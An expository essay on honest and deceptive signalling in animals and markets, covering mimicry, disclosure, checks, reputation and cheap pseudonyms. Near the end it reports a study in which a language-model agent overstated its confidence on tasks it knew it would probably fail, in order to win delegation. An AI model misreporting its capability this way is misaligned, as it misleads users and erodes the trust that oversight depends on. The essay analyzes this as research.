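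Holen and Sherratt (2020), in *Coping with danger and deception*, reviewed other models of repeated encounters, including choosing prey and searching for mates. They conclude that a higher chance of meeting something undesirable can make a receiver accept less or more. In the models they reviewed, the receiver accepts more only if the undesirable thing is worse than the alternatives but not harmful in itself.

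Suppose a bird finds one food item per minute of searching and takes four minutes to eat it. Good items contain 10 units of energy and poor ones 2. If half the items are good, a bird that eats only those gets 1.67 units per minute. A poor item yields only 0.5 units per minute of eating, so the bird should leave it. If one item in twenty is good, a bird that eats only good ones gets 0.42 units per minute, so poor items become worth eating. It should then also accept items it can't classify. But if the poor items were poisonous and lowered its energy, it should keep refusing them however rare good food became.

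Trimmer and colleagues' predators are plainly harmful, so their reversal seems to have a different source, the hunger that comes from fleeing. In both cases the rule for a single decision still holds, and Trimmer and colleagues' animals apply it at every step. But *b* and *c* depend on what the receiver will face next, so it is a mistake to treat them as fixed. A courier who meets one "road closed" notice a year can turn back at the slightest doubt. If notices are up on half her routes every day and she would lose her job after a few late parcels, she has to demand better evidence before turning back, even if more of the notices are true.

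### Why crude fakes survive

Many mimics resemble their models only roughly, which is puzzling if predators look closely. For example, many harmless snakes in the American tropics look only roughly like coral snakes. *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection* (Kikuchi and Pfennig, 2013) discusses eleven explanations. People may notice flaws that predators don't see, in which case the mimicry is better than it looks to us. Mimics may also lack the genetic variation to improve, or may do best by looking a little like several dangerous species at once.

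The best-supported explanation in their review follows from the acceptance threshold. A predator that risks serious injury should avoid anything even moderately like the dangerous species. Once a mimic is that similar, a closer resemblance adds little protection, so natural selection does little to improve it.

The threshold formula shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose half the striped insects in a meadow are wasps and half are harmless flies. Each group's appearance follows a bell curve on the same scale, and the two curves are equally wide. The table shows how many flies a bird with the best threshold would attack, depending on how different the average fly looks from the average wasp.

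| Difference between flies and wasps, in standard deviations | Sting as bad as a meal is good | Sting 20 times as bad | Sting 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 69% | 49% |
| 2 | 84% | 31% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 11% | 1% |
| 1 | 69% | 1% | 0% |

If a sting is 100 times as bad as a meal is good, flies that differ from wasps by 1.5 standard deviations are already almost safe, and perfect copying could save only another 1% of them. The same flies are in serious danger if a sting is no worse than a meal is good, and they would gain from a closer resemblance. Kikuchi and Pfennig therefore expect mimics to be more exact where they are common or nourishing, and cruder where their models are common or very harmful. They caution that biologists had tested the competing explanations thoroughly in only a few species.

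Tolerating crude fakes can be good policy for the receiver. A bird that refuses a fly with unconvincing stripes may well suspect that the fly is harmless, but missing a meal is a small loss compared with the risk of being stung.

### Berries that aren't berries

Receivers may also tolerate deception because they lose almost nothing by being fooled. *Dioscorea melanophyma*, a yam that has lost sexual reproduction, spreads by bulbils, small tubers that grow into clones of the parent. The bulbils are black and glossy like the berries of neighboring plants. *Berry Batesian mimicry enables bird dispersal of asexual bulbils in a yam* (Chen, Chomicki and colleagues, 2026) reports 22 bird species feeding on the bulbils. The birds carry the clones away from the parent plant.

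In feeding trials, the birds ate berries on every visit but rejected bulbils in more than 92% of approaches, after touching them. The yam benefits from the few bulbils they accept. A bird that approaches a bulbil by mistake loses a few seconds but doesn't risk poisoning. If the benefit of eating a berry is twenty times the harm of losing those seconds, a bird that can't tell berries from bulbils at a distance should investigate as long as more than one in 21 of them is a berry.

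Biologists disagree about what to call this. Suetsugu and Johnson (2026), in *Bird dispersal of fruit-like yam bulbils*, doubt that it is Batesian mimicry, in which the mimic's success depends on the presence of the model. They point out that birds visit the bulbils most from October to February, when fleshy fruit is scarce, and take more of them as berries become rarer. In their view, the yam may exploit a general attraction to things that look like food, without imitating any particular berry.

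Chomicki, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Suetsugu and Johnson*, answer that the color match is too exact for that. In a model of bird vision, the difference in color between the bulbils and 15 local kinds of berry was too small for a bird to notice. The yam displays its bulbils from July to May, so birds have plenty of time to learn from real berries that such objects are worth eating. Chomicki and colleagues attribute the extra visits in the lean months to hungry birds searching harder. They also argue that birds lose very little by making a mistake, which explains why they haven't learned to avoid bulbils from a distance.

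The seasonal pattern is weaker evidence against mimicry than Suetsugu and Johnson suggest. A bulbil is a poor find only compared with a berry, and in such cases Holen and Sherratt's models allow a receiver to accept more as good items become rarer. When berries are scarce, a bird has less to gain by spending those seconds elsewhere. But an inborn liking for black, glossy objects would produce the same pattern. Chomicki and colleagues also go too far in concluding from the color match that birds can't tell bulbils from berries before contact, since birds might recognize a bulbil by its shape, size or position on the plant. Suetsugu and Johnson propose testing whether birds take more bulbils near plants bearing dark berries, and Chomicki and colleagues welcome the test.

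## What can be shown or checked that a liar could not fake?

The yam's bulbils can fool a bird from a distance, but the birds in the feeding trials rejected nearly all of them after touching them, so touch must reveal a difference that the birds can't see from afar. Many false signals can be exposed by a check like this, and a receiver who knows which check to use can worry less about appearances.

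### Horns and tails

Biologists call a signal an *index* when a physical link ties it to the quality it shows, which makes it hard to fake. One example is the horn that male rhinoceros beetles use as a weapon. In *A Mechanism of Extreme Growth and Reliable Signaling in Sexually Selected Ornaments*, Emlen, Warren and colleagues (2012) found that the horn is more sensitive to nutrition than other parts of the body. They proposed that its cells respond more strongly to insulin and related growth factors, which reflect how well nourished the beetle is. A well-fed male may therefore have larger wings than a poorly fed one, but the difference in their horns is much greater.

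The male barn swallow's tail is more loosely linked to his quality. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) cites evidence that a female could learn almost everything she needs to know about a male from the tail length at which he flies best. A low-quality male with a longer tail would fly worse.

National Geographic's *How the rhino beetle got its horn (and why it cannot lie)* describes the beetle's horn as impossible to fake. That is probably right for a single beetle, since a hungry larva can't decide to grow a big horn, but it is less clear over many generations. The wings respond less than the horn to the molecules that link growth to nutrition, so the strength of the response can presumably evolve. A mutation that made the horn less sensitive to hunger could let a poorly fed male grow a bigger one than his condition warrants.

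In *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty*, Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry (2014) offer a possible reason why evolution hasn't broken the link. They added a mechanism of signal growth to a costly-signaling model and found that natural selection can favor an index because it keeps males from sending dishonest signals that would do them more harm than good. On this view, the insulin link makes a beetle's horn match his condition, and the link persists because a male that broke it to exaggerate his condition would be worse off.

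The 2018 model shows what a natural link is worth. Let *n* be the tail length at which a male flies best, *a* the length he grows and *p* the quality that females credit him with. With the model's scales set to 1, his fitness is

*w* = exp(*p* − ½(*a* − *n*)²).

The tail length best for flight, *n*, rises by *β* for each unit of male quality. Because females prefer longer tails, males grow them longer than *n*. For males well above the lowest quality, the excess is about 1/*β*. The table shows how much an honest male loses from this excess, and how much more he would lose by growing the tail of a male one unit better, even after counting the females' higher opinion of him.

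| Rise in best tail length per unit of quality (*β*) | Excess length | Fitness an honest male gives up | Further fitness he would lose by lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 86% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12% | 86% |

When a trait is strongly linked to a male's quality, lying is ruinous and honest males hardly need to exaggerate. Good males have to exaggerate a weakly linked trait a lot to stand apart from slightly worse ones. Biernaskie and colleagues suggest that the swallow's tail began with a strong link and the peacock's with a weak one.

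The trade-off theorists, who reject the handicap principle, accept much of this. In *The trade-offs of honest and dishonest signals* (2023), Számadó, Zachar and Penn agree, citing Biernaskie and colleagues, that an index is a mechanism and not an evolutionary explanation. They add that a physical constraint can become a trade-off once evolution has time to act on it. In their later article, Számadó and colleagues object that the index hypothesis confuses mechanism with evolutionary explanation. They still disagree with Biernaskie and colleagues, largely about whether to call the result costly signaling.

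Whether a signal is impossible to fake depends on the means available to the faker. A beetle cannot fake a signal until the right mutation arises in its lineage, but a person may only need a tool. For example, a high voice on the telephone is good evidence that the caller is a child until adults can get software that raises their pitch.

### Evidence that a sender can hide but not change

People can often choose whether to show their evidence, unlike a beetle, which can't hide its horn. Suppose every seller in a market has an official inspection report that grades her goods from 1 to 5, with all grades equally common. She can show the report for free or withhold it, but she can't alter it. Buyers pay a price equal to the grade they expect.

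If no seller shows her report, buyers pay 3, the average grade. A seller with a 5 can get 5 by showing hers, so she does. That lowers the average among the silent sellers to 2.5, which gives a seller with a 4 even more reason to show hers, and so on down the grades.

| Grades of the silent sellers | What buyers pay a silent seller | Who gains most by showing her report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | Grade 5 |
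| 1 to 4 | 2.5 | Grade 4 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | Grade 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | Grade 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

In the end only the worst sellers keep quiet, and buyers can read silence as a 1. Economists call this process *unraveling*.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version and credited the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. In Milgrom's model, a salesman with several pieces of data about a product can report them exactly, report them vaguely or conceal them, but he can't misreport them. Since he can always report exactly, the buyer never rates the product lower than the data justify. But a buyer who applies Bayes' rule is right on average over all products. If she never underrates a product, she can't overrate one either, because no underrating would balance the error. Her opinion therefore always matches the data.

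Being vague doesn't help the salesman. If he says only that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer should conclude that the product only just meets the standard. Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism".

In cheap talk, a listener can always reasonably ignore the speaker. Milgrom's game also has an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every report, but Milgrom sets it aside as unnatural because a buyer who ignored precise, relevant data would be acting against her own interest.

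Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst she has seen. So if a builder with 20 past customers offers references from three, a client who only has time for three should assume that references from the other 17 would be no better than the weakest of those three.

### When silence is innocent

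Unraveling can stop early if evidence is expensive to show. Suppose a seller has to pay 1.2 to show her report. Sellers with a 5 or a 4 still show theirs, and buyers pay the silent sellers 2, the average of the other three grades. A seller with a 3 would be left with 1.8 after the fee, so she stays silent too.

When disclosing evidence is costly, having more sources of information can hurt the receiver. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that each sender may then reveal less because others are revealing something. A seller who expects an independent review to lead buyers to the truth has less reason to pay to show her report, and buyers can lose more from not seeing the report than they gain from the review. When hiding evidence is costly instead, the effect reverses, because hiding it achieves less if the truth will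 probably come out anyway.

Silence is also ambiguous if the sender may have nothing to show. Milgrom's proof in effect assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he acknowledges that this is extreme. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, Hummel, Morgan and Stocken describe a seller whose product test is sometimes inconclusive. He reports the result if it shows high quality but says nothing if it shows low quality, so buyers can't tell a seller with a bad result from one whose test was inconclusive. In their model, some information always stays hidden in equilibrium.

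In the market with five grades, suppose one seller in five has no report, regardless of the quality of their goods, and cannot prove it. Sellers whose reports show a 1 or a 2 then pretend to have no report, and buyers pay all silent sellers 2.08. If half the sellers have no report, buyers pay 2.57. Sellers with bad reports gain from the buyers' doubt at the expense of sellers with excellent goods and no report, who get the same low price.

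Receivers may be too trusting of silence even when they should treat it as bad news. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were right on average. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

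So the senders weren't making a mistake. If buyers won't assume the worst and instead pay silent sellers 2.5, sellers with a 1 or a 2 are right to keep quiet. Their average grade is 1.5, so buyers overpay by 1 on average. A VoxEU summary of the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. That would help most where customers rarely discover what a seller withheld, because they can't learn from experience what silence means.

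When someone doesn't show proof, how much you can infer depends on how likely they are to have it. If a city gives every food stall a free hygiene certificate, a stall that doesn't display one has probably done badly. But a flea-market trader without a receipt for an old lamp may never have had one.

### What a check is worth

Instead of waiting for evidence, a receiver can look for it. Let *q* be the chance that a message is true, *b* the gain from accepting a true one and *c* the loss from accepting a false one. Rejecting brings 0. Without a check, the receiver gets the larger of 0 and *qb* − (1 − *q*)*c*. With a perfect check, she accepts all the true messages and none of the false ones, which brings *qb* on average. The check is therefore worth

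the smaller of *qb* and (1 − *q*)*c*.

If she would have rejected the message without the check, checking lets her accept it if it is true, which is worth *qb*. If she would have accepted it, checking lets her reject it if it is false, which is worth (1 − *q*)*c*. The table gives the value of the check for a gain of 10 and two different losses.

| Chance that the message is true | Value of a check if a false one costs 10 | Value of a check if a false one costs 40 |
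|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1 | 4 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A check is worth most when *qb* equals (1 − *q*)*c*, because accepting and rejecting the message are then equally good. This isn't always the point at which the receiver is most uncertain whether the message is true. With a loss of 40, a check is worth most to her when the message is 80% likely to be true. A message that is almost certainly false is rarely worth checking, since she would ignore it anyway.

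Real checks let some false messages through. If a fraction *p* of them pass, a receiver who would otherwise accept the message gains (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)*c* from checking, which leads to Fearon's condition for when checking is worth the trouble. For a receiver who would otherwise reject it, the check is worth *qb* − (1 − *q*)*pc*, or nothing if that is negative. Suppose the message is 20% likely to be true, she gains 10 by accepting a true message and loses 40 by accepting a false one, and one fake in ten passes. If she accepted whatever passed, she would gain 2 on average from true messages and lose 3.2 from false ones, so she should reject the message even if it passes. This check is no use to her even if it's free, although it would be valuable to someone who started out more trusting.

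### Birds that taste before they swallow

A bird can check its prey by tasting it. *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* (He, Pagani-Núñez and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of whether wild birds do this more when the prey's appearance is less reliable. The researchers used 4,800 mealworms at 12 sites, six in subtropical Nanning, China, and six in the colder city of Kyoto. They injected the "models" with bitter quinine and the "mimics" with water, then fixed both to squares of the same color so that birds couldn't tell them apart by looking. A second color marked harmless controls. The share of mimics ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, with one site in each city for each share.

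After two hours, He and colleagues counted the prey that birds had attacked but only partly eaten, and called this taste rejection. In both cities, birds rejected the largest share of the prey when 40% or 60% were mimics. Across all the sites, birds rejected an average of 11% of the models and mimics in Nanning and 14% in Kyoto.

Birds in Nanning rejected an average of 35% of the prey they attacked, compared with only 16% in Kyoto. In Nanning, rejection was most common when all the prey were bitter and least common when none were. In Kyoto, it again peaked in the middle. Birds there attacked almost everything, even when most of it was bitter. He and colleagues think the short, cold winter days made them hungrier. If a bird is so hungry that a bitter mealworm is better than nothing, *c* is negative and tasting has no value, since the bird will eat the mealworm either way. That may explain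 why rejection was rare in Kyoto, but not why it peaked in the middle.

He and colleagues see the results as confirmation that birds seek more information when they are less certain. The evidence is weaker than that, because they counted how many prey the birds rejected, not how many they tasted. A bird that tasted a mealworm and then ate all of it left nothing to count. Suppose birds taste everything they attack and reject only the bitter prey, and that they attack 20% of the prey when 20% are mimics, 50% when 50% are, and 80% when 80% are. They would reject 16%, 25% and 16% of the prey, which peaks in the middle even though they tasted every mealworm they attacked at all three sites. Nanning's results look much like this.

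Kyoto's results don't, since birds there attacked nearly all the prey at every site. But Kyoto's birds also rejected the harmless controls at significantly different rates across sites. Each share of mimics was tested in only one park, so differences between the parks could have produced some of the pattern.

He et al. expected birds' useful tasting to peak when about 50% of the prey were mimics, because the mixture is then most variable. By the formula for the value of a check, the peak should be there only if a bitter mealworm is about as bad for the bird as an edible one is good. A sharper test would be to use a nastier poison, which should move the peak to a higher share of mimics.

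*Automimicry destabilizes aposematism* (Gamberale-Stille and Guilford, 2004) supports the basic idea with a laboratory experiment. Domestic chicks were given green and brown crumbs, and in most treatments some or all of the green ones were bitter. The chicks' sampling changed with the share of green crumbs that were edible, and the results suggested that they could tell good crumbs from bad by sampling.

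The harmless green crumbs stood for *automimics*, members of a poisonous species that show its warning colors but contain no poison. These cheats don't use resources to make poison, so they should multiply until predators can no longer rely on the warning. Cautious tasting can prevent this. Suppose making poison reduces an animal's offspring by 5%, and predators release poisonous animals unharmed after a taste but eat the others. A cheat then does better than a poisonous animal only while predators taste fewer than 5% of the animals. As cheats become more common, predators taste more often, and the cheats lose their advantage. Gamberale-Stille and Guilford conclude that warning colors may be stable only because some predators taste the animals despite the colors.

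Some cheats survive even though tasting works so well. Among the reasons the biologists Graeme Ruxton and Michael Speed suggested in 2006 is that careful tasting takes time that a predator could spend on other prey, so predators don't always do it.

A few good experiences can make predators careless when they should be tasting more cautiously. *A Lizard Predation Experiment Demonstrates Batesian Ant Mimicry in Camponotus lateralis* describes lizards that had learned to avoid a bad-tasting ant. After eating harmless mimics from a neighboring bowl, they went back to the bad-tasting ants and seemed to eat one or two hastily, without examining them.

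### Checks that stop people from lying

Tasting removes cheats one at a time. People can foresee a check, so it can also stop them from lying in the first place. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, set out the arithmetic for someone who gains *V* if a false report succeeds and loses *L* if the receiver detects it. With a chance *D* of detection, lying brings (1 − *D*)*V* − *DL* on average. If a false report takes no more effort than a true one, lying stops paying when

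*D* > *V* / (*V* + *L*).

This is the same fraction as the clerk's rule for inspecting ID cards. If the penalty is 99 times the gain, a 1% chance of detection is enough. *D* is the chance that a check happens multiplied by the chance that it exposes the lie, so a clerk who misses half the fakes has to inspect twice as many cards. If a false report takes extra effort, *e*, the numerator falls to *V* − *e*. (Bańka and Chudziak's printed inequality has the sign of this term reversed.)

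In one test of such checks, two language-model agents played a trader who proposed deals and a risk manager who could audit the trader's claims at random. The manager rarely approved a bad deal at any audit rate tested. This is reassuring about the whole system but doesn't show how much the audits contributed. The manager also turned down borderline proposals that came without claims it could check.

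Checks deter lying best when would-be liars know how often checks happen but can't predict when. If a ticket inspector boards only on Mondays, passengers can travel without paying for the rest of the week.

Deterrence also requires someone to keep checking when lies are rare. A receiver who checks only when it benefits her will stop at that point, and lying will become worthwhile again. A railway can avoid this by committing to a fixed rate of inspection. If the fine is five times the fare and inspectors check a random 21% of passengers, someone without a ticket pays 1.05 fares on average, so buying a ticket is cheaper. The inspectors will then catch hardly anyone, and a manager who judges them by how many people they catch might get rid of them.

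All of this depends on *L*. If a liar loses nothing when a check exposes the lie, the formula gives a required detection rate of 100%. The innkeeper at the fork has almost nothing to lose, because her notice is unsigned and a walker who finds it false can do little more than tear it down.

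## Can punishment and reputation keep cheap messages honest?

A used-car dealer has more to lose by lying than the innkeeper does. In an example from Lachmann and colleagues, the dealer tells a buyer that a car gets 30 miles per gallon when it gets 20. Lying takes no more effort than telling the truth, but the buyer knows where to find him when she discovers the lie.

As with random checks, the dealer has to weigh the chance of detection, *D*, and the penalty, *L*. But he keeps his gain, *G*, even if the buyer finds out, so lying doesn't pay if

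*G* < *D* × *L*.

Suppose a car dealer can add 1,000 to the price by understating how much fuel a car uses, but an angry buyer can cost him 4,000 through a lawsuit and bad publicity. The lie loses him money on average if the chance of getting caught is above 25%. Anyone who fills the tank a few times learns how much fuel the car uses, so the chance may well be 80%, and the lie would cost him 3,200 on average. Falsely claiming that the car had only one previous owner might also add 1,000 to the price. But if only one buyer in ten ever finds out, that lie costs him 400 on average and is profitable. A buyer may therefore be able to trust the dealer about fuel use but not about previous owners.

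*The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2020) reports an experiment in which experts made announcements to investors. The investors could detect some lies afterwards, while others remained deniable. When experts could build a reputation, they told fewer detectable lies but just as many deniable ones.

Even without a lawsuit, a liar can also lose future business. Suppose a mechanic earns 50 from each honest visit by a regular customer, and after each visit there is a 90% chance she will come back. He can expect 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9 more visits, worth 450. Telling her that sound brakes need replacing would earn him an extra 200. If she were sure to find out and never return, he would lose more than he gained. If she had only a one-in-three chance of finding out, the lie would cost him 150 on average, so he would be better off lying. If the customer is a motorist passing through,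 he has no future visits to lose.

This kind of honesty also depends on the mechanic making a profit from honest work. If competition cuts that profit to 5 per visit, the customer's future business is worth only 45 to him, and the threat of losing it won't stop a lie worth 200.

### From sparrows to sentences

Lachmann and colleagues used the same idea to explain how human language can work between people whose interests conflict. Peacocks and sparrows both advertise their quality to others who might be deceived. They argue that peacocks use costly signals because a peahen can't check a male's genes before she mates, while sparrows use cheap ones because a sparrow that doubts a rival's badge can move closer or start a fight. They predict that animals and people will use cheap signals when their interests coincide or when the receiver can check the claim, and costly signals otherwise.

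Leaving the penalty to receivers also allows words to be cheap and their sounds arbitrary, because a listener who punishes false requests can fit the penalty to the whole sentence. In Lachmann and colleagues' example, a man asks a relative for food by naming an item ("goat", "rabbit" or "apple") and a number. If the words themselves had to be costly enough to keep speakers honest, the cost of saying "two" would have to stop someone who needs one goat from asking for two. The same cost would then keep anyone from asking for two apples.

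Listeners also don't have to punish every falsehood. If the dealer had said that the car got 10 miles per gallon, he would have been just as wrong, but the buyer would have been unlikely to sue. Lachmann and colleagues expect people to punish misleading claims that harm them and ignore the others.

Deterring lies takes a larger penalty when receivers sometimes punish honest senders by mistake. Suppose buyers catch 30% of liars but also wrongly accuse 5% of honest dealers. Being honest then reduces the chance of a penalty by only 25 percentage points, so deterring a lie worth 1,000 takes a penalty above 4,000 instead of 3,333. Honest dealers would also lose at least 200 each on average. Lachmann and colleagues argue that this favors clear and precise language, because misunderstandings are harmful when listeners do the punishing.

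They acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why receivers would go on punishing liars. A sparrow that attacks a cheat may get hurt, and a buyer who sues spends time and money on a case that mostly protects later buyers. If every buyer leaves suing to someone else, *L* falls to zero. Even complaining can be risky. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, note that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when a trader deserved it, apparently because users feared getting negative feedback in return.

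The mechanic's customer doesn't have this problem, since she protects herself by going elsewhere. Reputation therefore needs less explanation than punishment. Marsili adds that gossip makes reputation much more powerful, because one disappointed customer can warn many others. But gossip is also a cheap signal, and a rival garage could spread a false story, so people also have to judge whoever passes on the warning.

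### Do sparrows' badges tell the truth?

The evidence now looks poor for the textbook case of a cheap signal that rivals keep honest, the black bib of the male house sparrow. *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias* (Sánchez-Tójar, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2018) combined 13 published studies with six unpublished data sets. The correlation between a male's bib size and his dominance rank averaged only about 0.2, and the uncertainty range included zero. A correlation of 0.2 means that bib size accounts for about 4% of the variation in rank.

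The published studies showed a moderate link, while the average link in the unpublished data was close to zero. The published link also shrank over time, and in recent studies it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Researchers were probably more likely to publish results that supported the idea.

Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues measured whether males with big bibs rank higher. They didn't measure whether other sparrows attack a male whose bib is too big for him, which may well happen. But if bib size predicts rank so poorly, there is little honesty for those attacks to explain. Bibs could still matter between strangers, because most of the studies used small captive groups whose members may have known each other well enough to ignore bib size.

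Other findings fit parts of the original account. The review *Sensitive periods during the development and expression of vertebrate sexual signals* covers three studies that tested whether nutrition affects the size of house sparrows' bibs. None found an effect, which suggests that a big bib takes few resources to grow. Another study in the review found that bibs grew larger when males molted in aggressive company, so a bib may partly reflect a bird's recent neighbors. *Morphological characteristics convey social status signals in captive tree sparrows* reports that in this related species, badge size predicted which birds dominated in threats, while bill length predicted which dominated in attacks, as one would expect if a badge influences a dispute only until the birds start fighting.

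### Calls between animals that meet again

Animals that meet often can punish a liar by no longer believing it. Silk, Kaldor and Boyd (2000), in *Cheap talk when interests conflict*, analyzed a model in which cheap signals evolve between animals with conflicting interests, as long as the same individuals interact repeatedly. Earlier models had allowed this only if both animals had a strong enough interest in coordinating, whereas the animals in this model have none.

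The reasoning is similar to the mechanic's. Suppose a high-ranking monkey approaches a lower-ranking one with a soft call that means she comes in peace. If the lower-ranking monkey believes the call, she stays where she is. A false call would let the high-ranking monkey surprise her and take food worth 4, but the victim would run away from the caller in future. If each peaceful meeting is worth 1 to the high-ranking monkey, she should call honestly as long as she expects more than four further peaceful meetings.

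Silk and colleagues also present data indicating that female rhesus macaques use honest, low-cost calls to ease interactions when their interests conflict. Female baboons grunt more often to lower-ranking females than to higher-ranking ones, as expected if the grunts reassure those with the most to fear.

Such observations are good evidence that the calls are honest, but they don't establish that the fear of losing credibility keeps them honest. Observations of animals ignoring known liars would better support that claim. Marsili cites some in other species, including vervet monkeys and ground squirrels, where individuals that often give unreliable signals lose their audience or their place in the group.

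### Building trust in order to spend it

A sender may want to be believed so that a bigger lie will work later. In 1985 Joel Sobel modeled a receiver who doesn't know whether an adviser is a friend or an enemy and learns after each message whether it was true. According to Morris's summary in *Political Correctness* (2001), the enemy sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

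In a simple version, an officer receives two reports, the first on a minor matter with a stake of 1 and the second on a major matter with a stake of 10. When she acts on a report, she gains the stake if the report is true and loses it if the report is false. When she ignores a report, she neither gains nor loses. Friendly informants always tell the truth. Enemy informants gain whatever she loses and lose whatever she gains.

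Suppose 60% of informants are friends. An enemy who lies at once gains 1, and the officer never believes him again. An enemy who tells the truth first loses 1, then gains 10 by lying about the major matter, so all the enemies begin with the truth. The officer is still right to act on the second report, which brings her 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. But she learns nothing about the informant from the first report, because friends and enemies both send a true one.

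If only 40% of informants are friends and every enemy told the truth first, the officer would ignore the second report, and the enemies would gain nothing from their reputations. In equilibrium, a third of the enemies lie immediately. That leaves four friends and four enemies in good standing out of every ten informants, and the officer acts on a fifth of their second reports. An enemy who waits therefore gets 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 on average, the same as one who lies at once.

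So a record of true messages is good evidence of honesty only if a liar would have been tempted to lie earlier. If 60% of informants had been friends and the second matter had been worth 1.5 instead of 10, an enemy would have got only 0.5 by waiting. Every enemy would then have lied in the first report, so a true report would have proved that the informant was a friend. During the Second World War, German intelligence took over part of the Soviet spy network known as the Red Orchestra and kept transmitting to Moscow, including some accurate and important information, so Moscow could not safely judge a new message by the accuracy of the previous one.

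Concern for reputation can also make a well-meaning adviser lie. In Morris's model, the adviser either shares the client's interests or always wants to push the client in one direction. A biased financial adviser, for example, may want to unload a stock. Because biased advisers recommend the stock more often, recommending it makes any adviser look biased, even if the stock later does well. A well-meaning adviser who thinks the stock is good may therefore advise against it to protect her influence over later decisions.

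An honest adviser has reason to care about her later influence. Suppose her information is right 90% of the time and the client begins with even odds. In the last round of the model, when nobody has a reputation left to protect, a "buy" recommendation raises the client's estimate that buying is right to 63% if he thinks the adviser is 50% likely to be honest, and to 83% if he thinks she is 90% likely to be. If the honest adviser cares enough about this later influence, her earlier advice conveys no information. Reputation also restrains biased advisers and helps clients identify them, so Morris doesn't conclude that it is useless. Which effect is largest depends on the circumstances.

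### An AI agent that reports its own confidence

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) applies these ideas to an AI agent that tells a user how likely it is to complete a task. The user then either pays the agent to do the task or does it herself at greater expense. She doesn't know how capable the agent is, or whether it is honest or reports whatever earns it the most fees over time.

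Suppose a user values success at 10 and can either complete the task herself at a cost of 4 or pay an agent 1 to attempt it. She does better to delegate if the agent's chance of success is above 70%. Suppose also that half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. If honest agents claim high confidence only on easy tasks and strategic agents claim it on every task, a confident report is worth acting on only if at most half of all agents are strategic.

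Arghal and colleagues prove that fully honest reporting can't be an equilibrium in their two-period game. If the user believed that every agent reported honestly, she would blame bad luck when a confident agent failed. A strategic agent would then exaggerate, because doing so wouldn't hurt its reputation. The user sees how the agent performs only if she delegates the task, so an agent that expects to fail may understate its confidence to get her to do the task herself. Agents understate their confidence only when the user thinks honest agents are a minority.

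They then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. The exaggeration persisted on real tasks, where the model had to estimate its own accuracy. They calculate that reporting this way would destroy 68% of what users could gain from delegating. About 71% of that loss comes from information missing from the reports, so even a user who understood exactly how the model exaggerated would lose nearly half the possible gains.

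The model was playing a game that rewarded it for getting work, so the 56% is not an estimate of how often AI assistants exaggerate in ordinary use. But the model knew its true chances, so it didn't exaggerate out of ignorance. Training a model to estimate its chances more accurately wouldn't solve this problem unless the model also had a reason to report the estimate.

### Names that cost nothing to replace

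A bad reputation punishes a liar only while it stays attached to them. Friedman and Resnick describe a woman who told an online eating-disorder group a false story about her illness and an abusive boyfriend. After the members found her out, she appeared in other groups with new stories, the last known being that she was "dying of AIDS".

In their model, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other gets −1. Some players leave after each round and newcomers replace them.

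If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous round. A player who cheats gains 1 extra point but gets −1 instead of 1 in the next round. Cheating therefore gains nothing on average if the player has at least a 50% chance of staying for another round. If players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer, receive cooperation, and cheat again.

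The players can stop this by treating newcomers badly. Established players cheat each newcomer, who cooperates anyway and gets −1. A player who takes a new name then loses about as much as under the old punishment, but genuine newcomers lose the same amount. If 10% of the players are new in each round, about 18% of the pairs match a newcomer with an established player. Each of these pairs gets a total of 1 instead of 2, which lowers the average payoff by about 9%.

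Friedman and Resnick prove that if even a small share of players are malicious or make mistakes, no equilibrium can sustain much more cooperation than mistreating newcomers does. Players could instead trust newcomers until somebody cheats and then all stop cooperating. In theory this threat keeps every player honest, but one malicious person or one typing mistake would end all cooperation.

An entry fee would also make names expensive to replace, but it would keep out people who had little to gain from joining. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single pseudonym per community, which can't be replaced and doesn't reveal their identity. A troublemaker would then have one reputation across all the support groups in that community. This would help less against Sobel's enemy, who needs only one big lie.

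Publishers can also use many names at once. Marsili describes a network of more than 400 fake news sites under one operator. When readers discover that one site is fraudulent, the others can continue, and readers who see a story on several of them may mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. A fully anonymous author has no reputation to lose, so readers should give anonymous claims less weight. Marsili points out that some users of anonymous forums respond by identifying themselves, for instance by posting a photograph with the date and time.

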